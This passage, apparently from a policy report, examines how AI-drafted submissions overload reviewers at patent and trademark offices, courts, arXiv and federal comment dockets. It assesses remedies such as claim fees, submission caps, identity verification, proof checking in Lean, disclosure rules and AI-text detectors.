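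Legal filings written with AI also bring a new kind of error, invented citations. A model asked for supporting cases may supply a plausible name, court and year for a decision that doesn't exist, and someone has to look it up to find out. In January 2026, leaders of the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the USPTO that hears trademark appeals, oppositions and cancellations, said it was receiving more and more such filings. Robertson (2026), in *US TTAB is doing more with less, but faces increasing AI hallucinations*, reports that the board also processed a record number of cases in 2025 with a slightly smaller staff. The board doesn't seem to have published a count of the invented citations.

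An invented case is fairly quick to catch because a database search shows whether it exists, but a real case that doesn't support the argument takes longer because somebody has to read it.

### Polish as a sign of quality

Busy reviewers have always judged submissions partly by how well they were written. Suppose 30 of 100 papers are good, and 24 of the good ones and 14 of the weak ones are polished. An editor who reads only the 38 polished papers finds 24 good ones. If AI makes all 100 look polished, the editor has to read about 80 to find 24 good ones, roughly twice as many, even though the number of submissions has not changed.

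Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of this in the preprints they studied. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they had no detectable AI text, but less likely if they did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. However, the detector mostly identifies papers whose authors left a model's wording unchanged, so part of the reversal may reflect careless authors.

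Both studies measure prose with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence and word length, but Kusumegi and colleagues treat hard-to-read text as a traditional sign of merit, while Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing. At *Organization Science*, the journal Gartenberg and colleagues studied, editors were slightly more likely to reject papers that were hard to read, and they still picked out most of the heavily machine-written ones. Experienced editors judge papers by more than surface polish, at least when the text comes from models available up to early 2026.

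### A model of the loss

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models what happens when weak researchers can easily produce work that looks ambitious. Researchers know how good their ideas are, but the editor sees only each paper's scope and uses it to decide how deeply to review the paper. Scope helps the editor tell strong researchers from weak ones when ambitious projects take too much effort for weak researchers to imitate.

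Suppose a weak researcher values a thorough review of a large project at 10 and a lighter review of a small project at 6. If the large project takes 5 more units of effort, the researcher chooses the small one, because the thorough review adds only 4. If AI cuts the extra effort to 1, the large project becomes the better choice. The editor can then demand still larger projects, which take reviewers longer to check, or narrow the difference in value between the two reviews to 1, which gives strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more.

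Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap eventually takes more reviewer time than any budget allows. Beyond some point, making submissions easier to produce never increases the knowledge that a given number of reviewer hours establishes and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Reviewers in the model volunteer less time when each hour achieves less, so they may then withdraw and make the loss worse.

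In Naito's inequality, the trouble comes from growing volume or longer reviews. In Achim's model, the number of researchers is fixed and the harm comes entirely from the editor's weaker ability to sort them, so a limit on submissions wouldn't fix it.

The result assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but no easier to review. Achim shows that better checking tools or better information before review would help. The model also includes no data that could be used to estimate when the decline starts. The evidence on reviewers is mixed too. Achim cites figures from a large submission system showing that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number of acceptances held roughly steady.

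Patent examiners are salaried and don't choose their cases, so the point about reviewers withdrawing applies poorly to them. The point about sorting would apply to an office that gave longer applications more examination time, because AI makes longer applications easy to write.

In Achim's model, if the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. Editors come closest to this in mathematics.

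### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

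About 45% of the papers, roughly 325, came with proof code in Lean, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody needs to follow these arguments line by line to know that they hold. Checking a thousand more would take computer time but very little of a mathematician's time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem in the paper's title, and decide whether the result is new and interesting.

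The other 400 or so papers need human readers. If an expert took ten hours on each (an invented figure), reading them all would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The three withdrawn papers were presumably in this group, since Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps.

At a panel of statistics journal editors in August 2026, Lan Wang warned that an AI-written proof can be written confidently but contain an error that reviewers miss. Paul Albert doubted that an AI checker would help, because it might repeat the mistake. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) records that the panel left the question open. Albert's worry is a good reason not to use one language model to check another's proofs. It doesn't apply to Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step obeys fixed rules.

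A mechanical check therefore removes most of the work that a large volume of submissions creates, provided the submitter supplies something the machine can check. Ma (2026) explains in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that ordinary papers don't, because prose leaves out much of how an argument's claims, evidence and assumptions fit together, and every reader has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors submit that structure with the paper, so that they do the work once for all readers, but accepts that outside mathematics this would make inspection easier without proving anything.

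Patent law mostly lacks such a check because an application doesn't contain all the information needed to judge the invention, whereas a proof file contains everything Lean needs to check the proof. Whether the engineer's bicycle lock is new depends on the prior art, and a search that finds no earlier version doesn't prove the lock is new. Obviousness is a matter of judgement, and enablement depends on how metal, wire and sensors behave, which software can simulate for only a minority of inventions.

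Software can check smaller things in a patent application, such as whether a cited document exists, whether its date is early enough and whether a claim uses a term the description never mentions. These checks would save examiners some time, but not on the parts of examination that take longest.

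## Fees and limits on filing

Proof-checking software can't do the hardest checks patent offices make, so the offices have good reason to limit how much people file. They can charge more for each submission or cap how much they accept from each filer.

### What a filing has to cost

Suppose a trademark squatter has a 30% chance of getting a registration that a victim will buy for $2,000, so each filing is worth $600 on average. The office charges $350, the USPTO's basic fee since January 2025 for an application in one class of goods, and preparing the application costs another $500. The squatter would lose an average of $250 per filing, so has no reason to file. If software cuts the preparation cost to $5, the squatter would make an average of $245 per filing, and the office would have to raise its fee to about $595 to deter the squatter again.

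Honest applicants pay the higher fee too. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are squatters, the other 900 pay an extra $220,500 in total, or $2,205 for each bad filing the office avoids. The office can spend that money on examiners. An honest applicant who also drafts with a chatbot now pays $600 in total, less than the $850 the application used to cost. But a café owner who always filled in the form herself pays $595 instead of $350, and one who still wants a lawyer pays $1,095.

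The office wouldn't have to keep raising the fee as software got cheaper, because the cost of preparing a filing can't fall below zero. Software that produces more convincing specimens is a bigger problem. If it doubled the squatter's chance of registration to 60%, each filing would be worth $1,200, and the fee would have to double too.

A partial refund would lower the cost of a higher filing fee for some honest applicants. The trademark office could charge everyone $595 and return $245 to owners who later prove that they use the mark. A squatter with no goods would lose the $245 unless it submitted fake proof of use. A small applicant, such as a café owner, would still have to find the extra $245 up front.

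### Charges by the claim and by the page

Patent offices already charge more for bigger applications. The European Patent Office (2009) explained in a notice on its new fee structure that applications had become much longer and more complex. It wanted to shift more of the cost to applicants and encourage them to file shorter texts with fewer claims.

The table shows how the charges have changed and the total claims fees for an application with 50 claims. The oldest amounts come from a newsletter by the law firm Hoffmann Eitle (2008), and the newest from the European Patent Office's *Decision of the Administrative Council of 11 December 2025 (CA/D 9/25)* (2026).

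| From | Charge per claim | Charge per page over 35, at filing | Claims fees for 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2008 | €45 from the 11th | None | €1,800 |
| April 2008 | €200 from the 16th | None | €7,000 |
| April 2009 | €200 from the 16th, €500 from the 51st | €12 | €7,000 |
| April 2026 | €290 from the 16th, €720 from the 51st | €17 | €10,150 |

Applicants reacted to the 2008 fee increase. *Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* (2016) reports that the number of claims in granted European patents started to fall that year. Independent claims, which stand alone, became longer and presumably more specific. But the office couldn't curb the use of divisional applications, which split material off an earlier application and keep its date. They help applicants put off a decision. The office now charges extra for chains of them, from €235 for a divisional of a divisional to €955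 from the fifth generation on.

Lefebre, Debackere and Willekens, in a 2025 working paper that Naito cites, found that applicants gave up depth but kept their patents about as broad. For the lock, that might mean keeping claim 1 and dropping claim 2. The broad claim usually takes the most searching, so the fee probably saved examiners less work than the fall in claims suggests.

Applicants can also split one application into two. Mondaq's *EPO gets tough on complex applications* suggested in 2008 that this might be cheaper for applications with 24 or more claims. Under the 2026 schedule, taking a second application through to grant costs €5,595 in basic fees, so splitting saves money only from about 53 claims, not counting page and renewal fees. An office that raises its claims fee but not its basic fees may get more applications instead of shorter ones.

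The US Patent and Trademark Office charges $200 for each claim over 20 and $600 for each independent claim over three, according to its fee schedule. It raised these fees from $100 and $480 in January 2025, according to the law firm Troutman. Earlier evidence suggests that raising fees has a modest effect on the number of claims. Crouch (2006), in *Patent Prosecution*, found that the share of applicants who stayed within 20 claims rose from 61% to 65% after a previous fee increase.

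Extra length costs much less. The US patent office charges $450 for every 50 sheets beyond the first 100, according to omb.report, a site that collects US government filings. *The Expanding Patent Document* (Crouch, 2026) covers 7.6 million published applications from 2005 to early 2025. Over that period, the average description grew from about 7,600 words to over 13,000, while the number of claims fell. At 300 words a sheet, 13,000 words fill about 43 sheets, so the typical applicant could double the text without paying extra.

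Patent applications had been getting steadily longer for two decades before chatbots, and Crouch found no break in the trend when the law changed. The added length may have helped applicants. Grant rates rose from 52% for the shortest descriptions to 82% for those of the most common length, and fell again only for the very longest. This is a correlation, and short descriptions may come from weaker applicants. Someone with a language model can now write up to the free limit in minutes, but the examiner still has to read the result.

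Japan charges much more to examine a patent application than to file one. Filing costs 14,000 yen, while a request for examination costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 for each claim. A company that files 10,000 machine-drafted applications with ten claims each pays 140 million yen. Having them all examined would cost another 1.78 billion yen, but examining the best 200 would cost only 35.6 million. Because Japan examines applications only on request, the fee leads the company to do much of the sorting itself. In the United States, where examination is automatic, every applicant would have to pay a similar fee up front.

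### What keeps fees down

The USPTO may collect only enough in fees to cover its total costs, according to C4IP (2026), a coalition that campaigns for strong patent rights, so it couldn't set fees purely to deter bad filers. It can still shift charges from one fee to another, for example by raising the filing fee and lowering a later one.

Changing a fee is also slow. In *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), Kappos, who ran the office from 2009 to 2013, told Congress that the process takes about two years. If filings grow 30% a year, they rise 69% over those two years. He also said the office had used its fee-setting power seven times in fifteen years. Legis1's *Patent Office Faces December Deadline In Reform Debate* (2026) reports that Congress extended that power only through December 2026, while members argue over conditions that concern challenges to granted patents.

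An office funded by fees also loses income when a fee deters people. The USPTO froze hiring in the 2009 downturn, when collections fell for other reasons. By May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine, Kappos recalled. A deterrent fee does reduce the office's work, but an office with a small reserve could still lose trained staff before its workload and income balance out.

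Discounts for small applicants make deterrence harder. Small businesses, universities and independent inventors pay 40% of most US patent fees, and the poorest applicants, called micro entities, pay 20%. An extra claim over 20 therefore costs $200, $80 or $40. In the squatter example, a 60% discount would cut the $595 fee to $238 for anyone who could pass as a small business, so the full fee would have to reach almost $1,490 to deter. (The USPTO gives no such discount on trademark applications.)

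An inventor with more than four earlier applications generally can't claim the micro rate on grounds of income, which mildly limits volume. A bulk filer can get round this limit by spreading applications over many names. In 2022 Congress introduced fines of at least three times the unpaid amount for false claims to a discount, but nobody seems to have published a count of such claims.

### Caps on claims and papers

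In 2007, the USPTO tried to limit claims with a rule that allowed each application five independent claims and 25 in total without meeting extra requirements. Applicants who wanted more had to search the prior art and explain in writing why the claims deserved a patent. The same set of rules restricted continuations, which are follow-up applications that keep an earlier one's date.

The inventor Triantafyllos Tafas and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued, and a federal judge in Virginia blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect. In *Tafas v. Doll* (2009), a Federal Circuit panel held that the office could limit claims in this way, but that its restriction on continuations conflicted with the patent statute. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's decision. The office, by then under Kappos, withdrew all the rules in October 2009, before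 the rehearing, so no court has finally settled whether it may limit claims.

In 2006, before the office adopted the rule, Crouch suggested a high surcharge instead of fixed limits, and the office ended up closer to that approach. The 2007 rule would also work less well today. The search and written explanation it required for extra claims were a burden then, but a language model can now draft both, and an examiner would have to check them.

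The preprint server arXiv could limit submissions more easily, because nobody has a legal right to post there. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may submit up to two papers a month, in any field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

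闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a rejected paper still counts against the monthly allowance because moderators have spent time on it. According to the article, submissions in the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold since 2024, while those in other categories had roughly doubled. Counting rejections gives authors a reason to hold back weak papers, but it also punishes a beginner who misunderstands the rules more than a fee of a few dollars would.

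Submissions did not fall in the first monthly figure. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, with a daily average about 1% higher. One month is too little to judge the author cap, and submissions might have risen faster without it.

The limit had little effect, probably for two reasons. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. More importantly, most authors were never near the limit. Under the new rule, September's mathematics authors could have submitted more than three times as many papers as they did. Most of the growth in that field came from new authors, which a limit per person does not prevent.

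### Naito's score and time budget

Naito's proposal combines prices and limits to keep the load within the V × L ≤ C limit. It avoids judging the quality of submissions, since a person's judgement uses up review time and a model's may be wrong. It begins with a score built from things a clerk could count, such as claims, pages and cited references.

The office divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field, ideally from before generative AI was common. It replaces any result below 1 with 1 and multiplies the results together. In symbols, the score is

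S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

where each x is a count divided by its median and each w is a weight, which the office estimates from its records of how long reviews took.

Suppose the median lock application has 15 claims, 30 pages and 20 references. The engineer files one with 30 claims, 90 pages and 10 references, so her ratios to the median are 2, 3 and 0.5, and the office raises the last to 1. With all weights set to 1, her score is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Without that adjustment, her short reference list would cut the score to 3, and an applicant could offset an overlong text by citing almost nothing.

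If the office's threshold is 3, her application is at twice the threshold and would have to go through a slower route, which Naito calls the exceedance pathway. An application under the threshold would go straight into the queue for review if it came from a verified person who hadn't used up an allowance of filings.

The second part caps the total time reviewers spend, say at 100 hours a week. Reviewers take cases in order, examine each as deeply as it needs, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. This stops managers from hiding an overload by shortening reviews, because an application that takes longer reduces the number finished that week. The queue can still grow: if 130 hours of work arrive every week, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week, and after a year a new case waits almost 16 weeks.

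To prevent that, the office has to make the slower route burdensome enough that people file less. Naito's example is waiting in person. An applicant would show identification at a designated office, wait there, show it again and receive a passcode for one submission. With a base time of two hours, the engineer's application would take her four hours. Naito doesn't recommend this version, but uses it to prove that a mechanism can make a verified person spend time on every extra submission without using reviewers' time or judging content.

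### Postage paid in computing

Making filers wait derives from a 1992 proposal by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. To fight junk email, they suggested requiring the sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for every message. Someone who sent ten emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer sending a million would need a great deal of computing.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton tested the economics in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004) and found that no level of difficulty would stop spammers without also stopping many legitimate senders. Spammers can solve any puzzle that is easy enough for ordinary senders, because they can use more powerful machines or hijack other people's.

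Puzzles would fail for public comments by the same arithmetic. If each comment required one minute of work from a processor rented at an assumed five cents an hour, the 20,000 emails in the South Coast campaign would have cost about $17. For a patent or trademark office, a puzzle has no advantage over a fee, because the applicant would spend the money on computing and the office would get none of it.

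Naito argues that waiting is different because computers can't multiply the hours of verified people. A rich filer can still hire others to wait. If labour costs $30 an hour, a wait of a little over eight hours would deter the squatter who makes $245 per filing, but at $3 an hour the wait would have to be about 82 hours. Waiting therefore becomes a wage cost, which is lowest for filers who can find the cheapest labour. Valuable filings are harder still to deter, and Naito calculates that the base time would have to exceed 166 hours for a submission worth $10,000 and scored at twice the threshold.

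### What the simulation found

Nobody has tried the whole scheme, so Naito simulated it 100,000 times, drawing values from the assumed ranges. The median time to overload was eight years with a limit on submissions and the score, compared with five years with only more reviewers and better tools. The scheme lasted longer in 91% of the draws, with a median gain of three years.

That gain depends on how long the score keeps working. Applicants will learn to write to it, and a language model can easily compress a filing to fifteen pages without losing scope. If the score's effect wears off within about six years, the scheme does better in fewer than half the draws, however strong the effect was at first. Naito also assumes that running the scheme takes money from hiring. In a pessimistic case, where the score removes half the load at first and stops working after five years, the scheme lasts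 longer in 20% of the draws and for less time in 31%.

Naito concedes that applicants may need only one or two years, which seems more realistic given what current models can do. If so, the score isn't worth its cost in a field that grows at 10 to 27% a year. The limit on submissions is more reliable. If it takes no money from hiring, it never does worse than extra reviewers alone, and where volume grows by 50 to 100% a year it does better in about 80% of the draws.

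The simulation's weak point is its assumption that that limit holds total volume to at most twice its starting level. A per-person limit can't guarantee this if new people keep arriving, as they have on arXiv and among Australia's self-filers. To hold the total down, the office would have to lower everyone's allowance as more people joined, or run a lottery.

Even when the scheme works, half of all demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median draw, compared with 82% without the scheme. Naito defends the scheme because it would make an office decide openly who waits, whereas a hurried office makes that choice without telling anyone.

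### Who gets shut out

Fees favour the rich, and higher fees favour them more. If a company expects $10,000 from each filing and a first-time inventor expects $1,000, any fee high enough to deter the company also deters the inventor. Naito therefore wants filers to spend time instead of money, because everyone has the same amount of time. But a shift worker loses wages by waiting and a salaried lawyer doesn't, and travelling to a designated office is much harder for applicants who are disabled or live far away. Naito would allow remote waiting and hardship waivers, which make the system fairer but also easier to evade.

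Of these measures, a limit per person treats people most equally, but patent offices would struggle to decide whether to count applicants, inventors or attorneys. A cap per applicant would restrict large manufacturers such as Toyota as well as anyone filing junk, and companies could avoid it by setting up subsidiaries. A cap per inventor would favour firms with many employees to name as inventors. A cap per attorney would penalise clients whose attorney files for many others.

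Limits can also conflict with legal rights. The TRIPS agreement, the main international treaty on intellectual property, requires members to let people obtain rights within a reasonable period. Courts have even less freedom to set limits, because access to a judge is a right, but they do restrict filings in narrower ways. Federal appeal briefs have length limits, and in California a person whom a court has found to be a vexatious litigant needs a judge's permission to start a new case without a lawyer. That rule works for a few notorious litigants but wouldn't work for thousands of new ones, because a judge has to read each proposed case.

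A charge of any kind is hardest to justify for public comments. At $5 per comment, the 20,000 South Coast emails would have cost $100,000, which an industry fighting a fee on its products could easily afford. A tenant with one objection might not think it worth $5. The charge would leave the agency with a larger share of comments from funded campaigns.

Filing dates also make limits harder to apply to patents. If an office copied arXiv and made the engineer wait until next month to file, a rival could file first and get the patent on her lock. Naito's scheme avoids this by recording the date as soon as she files and delaying only the review. But the office then has to accept every filing and publish most of them. As with Japan's deferred examination, examiners in the same field would have more texts to search, regardless of the cap on review time.

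## Identity checks, provenance and disclosure of AI use

Per-person limits work only if an office can tell people apart, and discounts for small applicants fail when a bulk filer files under other people's names. Offices have therefore started to ask for proof of who is filing, and some people want them to ask about AI use as well. A provenance requirement is a rule that makes submitters prove or declare who or what produced a submission.

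People credit identity checks and AI disclosure rules with verifying more than they do. There are three separate questions about a submission: whether a real person is accountable for it, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and whether it is true. If an engineer has a chatbot describe a lock she has built and files the description under her own name, the text is machine-written but true, and she is accountable for it. A trademark squatter who writes a false statement of use by hand and signs it with his real name would pass any check on identity or authorship.

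### Verified accounts and rented attorneys

The USPTO has taken identity checks furthest in trademarks. According to its April 2025 slides, a filer creates an account and chooses a role, such as owner, attorney or attorney's assistant. ID.me, a private company, checks the filer's identity and sends the result to the office, which then lets the account file. The office can see what each account files and suspend accounts that break the rules.

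The US Patent and Trademark Office requires foreign applicants to use a US-licensed attorney so that it has someone it can hold accountable. A squatter in Shenzhen can ignore the office's orders, but the attorney can lose her licence. Signatures also create accountability, because anyone who signs a paper for the office certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes its factual claims have evidence behind them and that she isn't filing it to run up the cost of a proceeding.

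The squatter in the earlier fee example made $245 per filing at the current fee. If the office caught one false filing in 20, it would need a penalty of roughly $4,900 per caught filing to make the business unprofitable. It has little chance of collecting that from a squatter abroad. A licence to practise law is usually worth far more than $4,900, so the attorney is the person the rule can deter.

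Filing firms got round this by renting attorneys' credentials, which the USPTO's slides list first among the abuses it faces. The identity check confirms that the attorney exists but can't show whether she read the filings. Reviewing each of Huanyee's 19,000 submissions for half an hour would have taken 9,500 hours, almost five years of full-time work. One attorney's name on all of them would stand out, but if a firm spread them over 20 rented names, each attorney would appear to have done 475 hours of work, which is unremarkable for a year's practice.

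The office therefore also looks for links between accounts. It blocks credit cards, takes suspicious applications out of the examination queue and refers attorneys who cooperate with filing firms to its disciplinary staff. In April 2025 it was still planning to verify that people who chose the attorney role were attorneys. Verification would stop firms from inventing attorneys or using real attorneys' names without their knowledge, but it wouldn't stop attorneys from renting out their accounts.

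Suspending an account puts some burden on a bulk filer, because each new account requires another real person with identity documents, but the burden is small for a firm with a large staff.

### Anonymous comments

Richard Revesz, who then ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, wrote in late 2024 that regulations.gov used a CAPTCHA to help ensure that commenters were human. He said his office was working on further checks at the point of submission.

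A puzzle that tests whether a commenter is human is much weaker than an identity check. It doesn't show whether the person at the keyboard is the person named on the comment, and paying someone to solve 20,000 puzzles would cost $20 to $60 at the prices quoted in the Washington State case. AI agents that can operate a web browser weaken the test further.

Real identity checks would catch a lot more. Good Authority's *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* argues that they could help prevent fraud, though people would still send letters prompted by campaigns. That seems right, because an identity check would stop a forger from using an old mailing list to comment in 2,000 other people's names, but it wouldn't stop a manufacturers' association from recruiting 2,000 cyclists to comment under their own.

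One objection to identity checks is that some people have good reasons not to give their names. A nurse might want to tell a health agency that her hospital ignores a safety rule, and an immigrant might want to comment on a proposal about deportation. American law gives anonymous speech considerable protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), however, it held that Washington State could generally release the names of people who sign referendum petitions, partly because disclosure helps expose forged signatures.

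A false name on a public comment has no direct legal effect, unlike a forged signature on a petition, which counts towards putting a measure on the ballot. An argument about the cost of bicycle alarms is as good or bad under a false name as under a real one. Names matter more when the writer relies on personal experience. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) describes false attribution as especially damaging if the supposed commenter claims to know a situation at first hand.

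Names also matter when somebody wants to count commenters. An agency could therefore make verification optional, consider every comment for its content, and publish a total only for verified ones. A verification company could confirm that a commenter is a real person who hasn't commented before, without passing on the name, so the nurse could be counted too. People without the right documents would be missing from the total, but the agency would still have to answer their arguments.

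An even cheaper measure is to email each named sender and hold the comment until someone clicks a link in the email. This would stop many comments sent in the names of people who never agreed to them, provided the forger can't read their email. It wouldn't stop comments from invented people with newly created addresses, which is roughly what the student produced in the net neutrality docket.

### What the Administrative Conference recommended

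The Conference adopted its advice on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021, before ChatGPT. It recommends different treatment for each:

- For mass comments, the government should give all agencies a common tool that finds duplicates, and agencies may invite organizers to send one letter with many signatures.
- For computer-generated comments, agencies should flag the ones they identify or store them separately, and disclose any that they rely on in the final rule.
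- For false attribution, people should be able to have their names removed from comments they didn't send, even after the deadline.

None of this advice binds an agency. The advice on duplicates has worked best. Revesz reports that one agency used a tool for detecting duplicates to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At three minutes per comment, that saves 13,500 hours of reading. The tool saves less time as chatbots give each supporter different wording.

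The advice on computer-generated comments depends on agencies recognizing them, which IRS officials say they cannot do. The remedy for false attribution relies on victims finding out, and few people search federal dockets for their own names. The remedy is still useful because one complaint can lead investigators to a whole batch of such comments. The Conference has since reopened the subject. It is taking public input until 28 December 2026 on how agencies process comments, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026).

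### H.R. 7528 and H.R. 9643

Congress has twice considered making part of this law. H.R. 7528, from the Louisiana Republican Clay Higgins, would have required agencies to verify that a human submitted each electronic comment. The House passed it by voice vote in May 2024, according to E&E News' *House approves bipartisan agency, rulemaking bills*.

A Senate committee removed that duty from the House version. The text it sent to the full Senate in December 2024 called only for reports on how common mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were, and provided no new money (U.S. Congress, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

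Higgins introduced a nearly identical bill, H.R. 9643, on 13 July 2026. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. Legis1 reports that the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. The reason for the split is unclear, since the proposal had passed by voice vote two years earlier and Higgins said he had changed the text to meet the minority's concerns. The bill doesn't appear to have reached a vote of the full House, and it will also lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

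The committee's version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), has four main requirements:

- Agencies must verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being is submitting each electronic comment.
- They must label comments that belong to a mass campaign, as far as they can reasonably tell.
- The White House budget office must issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency must set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments within a year.
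- GAO must report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

The bill as introduced would also have let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies, as the Environmental Protection Agency already does. The committee's version drops that option. Neither version changes how agencies must consider mass comments.

The bill's human check applies to whoever submits the comment, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's letter passes. The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, but doesn't require agencies to label or reject such comments. It doesn't require an identity check either, so someone who creates false profiles by hand would also pass. Yet Higgins says in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that the effort began when his side noticed identical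 comments from false profiles, many of them the work of one person.

The check could also hinder legitimate groups. Regulations.gov has an interface that lets organizations use software to upload their supporters' comments in bulk. Unless the guidance exempts identified organizations, they might have to send their supporters to the website to comment individually, which would make duplicates harder to manage. The Conference's suggestion of one letter with many signatures would avoid that.

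Labels for mass comments may not cover machine-generated campaigns, because a comment qualifies only if it is identical or "substantively identical" to others. It is unclear whether thousands of chatbot letters with the same objection but different anecdotes would meet that test. Campaigns that vary the wording might escape a label that would apply to those whose members honestly copy a template.

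Advocacy groups worry about treating organized participation as suspect. In 2021, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* asked agencies not to handle genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones. The consumer group Public Citizen takes a similar position on AI. Its policy memo, by Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, opposes any measure that would stop people from using AI to write or edit their own comments, but wants technology that identifies fraudulent ones. It also advises campaigners to avoid vendors that generate comments with AI until more is known. (The memo describes the South Coast emails as AI-generated, which nobody has established.)

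### Human inventors and AI drafts

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor under US patent law must be a human being. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing beacon. Courts in Britain and Australia also ruled against him.

The USPTO has changed its guidance on how much a person must contribute to an invention made with AI. The first version, in February 2024, borrowed a test for joint inventors and required a person to have contributed significantly to each claim. The November 2025 version drops that test when only one person worked with the AI, and requires only that the person conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite idea of it.

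If the engineer tells a model that passing lorries keep setting off her lock's alarm, and it suggests sounding the alarm only after three seconds of sawing, it is unclear whether she conceived that rule, because she supplied only the problem. Her claim to be the inventor is stronger if she tested different durations and settled on three seconds herself. An examiner would not see any of this, because the application only names her as the inventor, and the office ordinarily accepts that.

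The rule can still hurt a filer later. If she sues a competitor, its lawyers can demand her records, including her conversations with the model, and a court can invalidate the patent if none of the people named on it was the real inventor. An opponent of the Australian filer Nuwey might ask how its one named inventor conceived eight inventions a day. But this risk matters only for patents worth litigating. A filer who expects to use two patents in a hundred has little to fear for the other 98, and examiners still have to read all 100 applications.

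The office doesn't generally require applicants to disclose that AI helped write a document. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Cannot (Yet) File Your Trademark Applications* says the 2024 guidance on AI tools relies on existing duties. A person must review every filing, and that person's signature affirms the review. An AI system can't hold an account, and a human user can't sponsor one as a separate user. Patent applicants, however, must disclose AI use when it bears on patentability.

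Requiring applicants to declare AI use would be simple but would change very little. An examiner has to search the same prior art for the same claims whether or not an application is marked "drafted with AI". If examiners treated the mark as a bad sign, careful applicants would have a reason to leave it off, and dishonest ones would leave it off anyway. Knowing that AI was used doesn't necessarily reduce the work either. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that congressional staff now draft legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers who correct these drafts say it takes longer than writing a bill themselves. Those lawyers don't need a declaration to know AI was used, but they still have to correct the drafts.

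Declarations of AI use would have some statistical value. If most honest filers declared their use, the office could compare how often declared and undeclared applications pass examination. It would need to promise that a declaration would not affect the individual case.

### Detectors

Software that estimates whether a model wrote a text could in principle replace the declaration, but early detectors often misclassified the work of second-language writers. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Weixin Liang ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share wrongly flagged fell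 to about 12%.

Newer detectors are far more accurate. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Pangram, the program used in the studies of *Organization Science* and court complaints, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on passages under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to look human. That result makes the old claim that detection is impossible hard to defend. It is weaker evidence about determined filers, who can keep rewriting a text until a detector passes it, and about models released since the test.

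An AI detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many human-written comments in a large docket. Suppose a docket has 40,000 comments, 4,000 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 95% of the AI comments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 3,800 AI comments and 360 human ones, so about one flag in 12 would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the human comments, that number would drop from 360 to 36.

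Detectors are better at estimating how much AI text a large set of filings contains than at judging a single filing. In the sample of court complaints, a 1% error rate could explain all of the AI text that Pangram found for 2023, but only a small part of the 18% it found for 2026. Researchers can correct an average for such errors, but the correction doesn't help a person whose comment an agency wrongly discards.

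A correct result can also mislead, as with Embratel's genuine filing. A comment written in Spanish and translated by a model would probably get a high score, even if it were the only comment from the writer's town.

### Watermarks and content credentials

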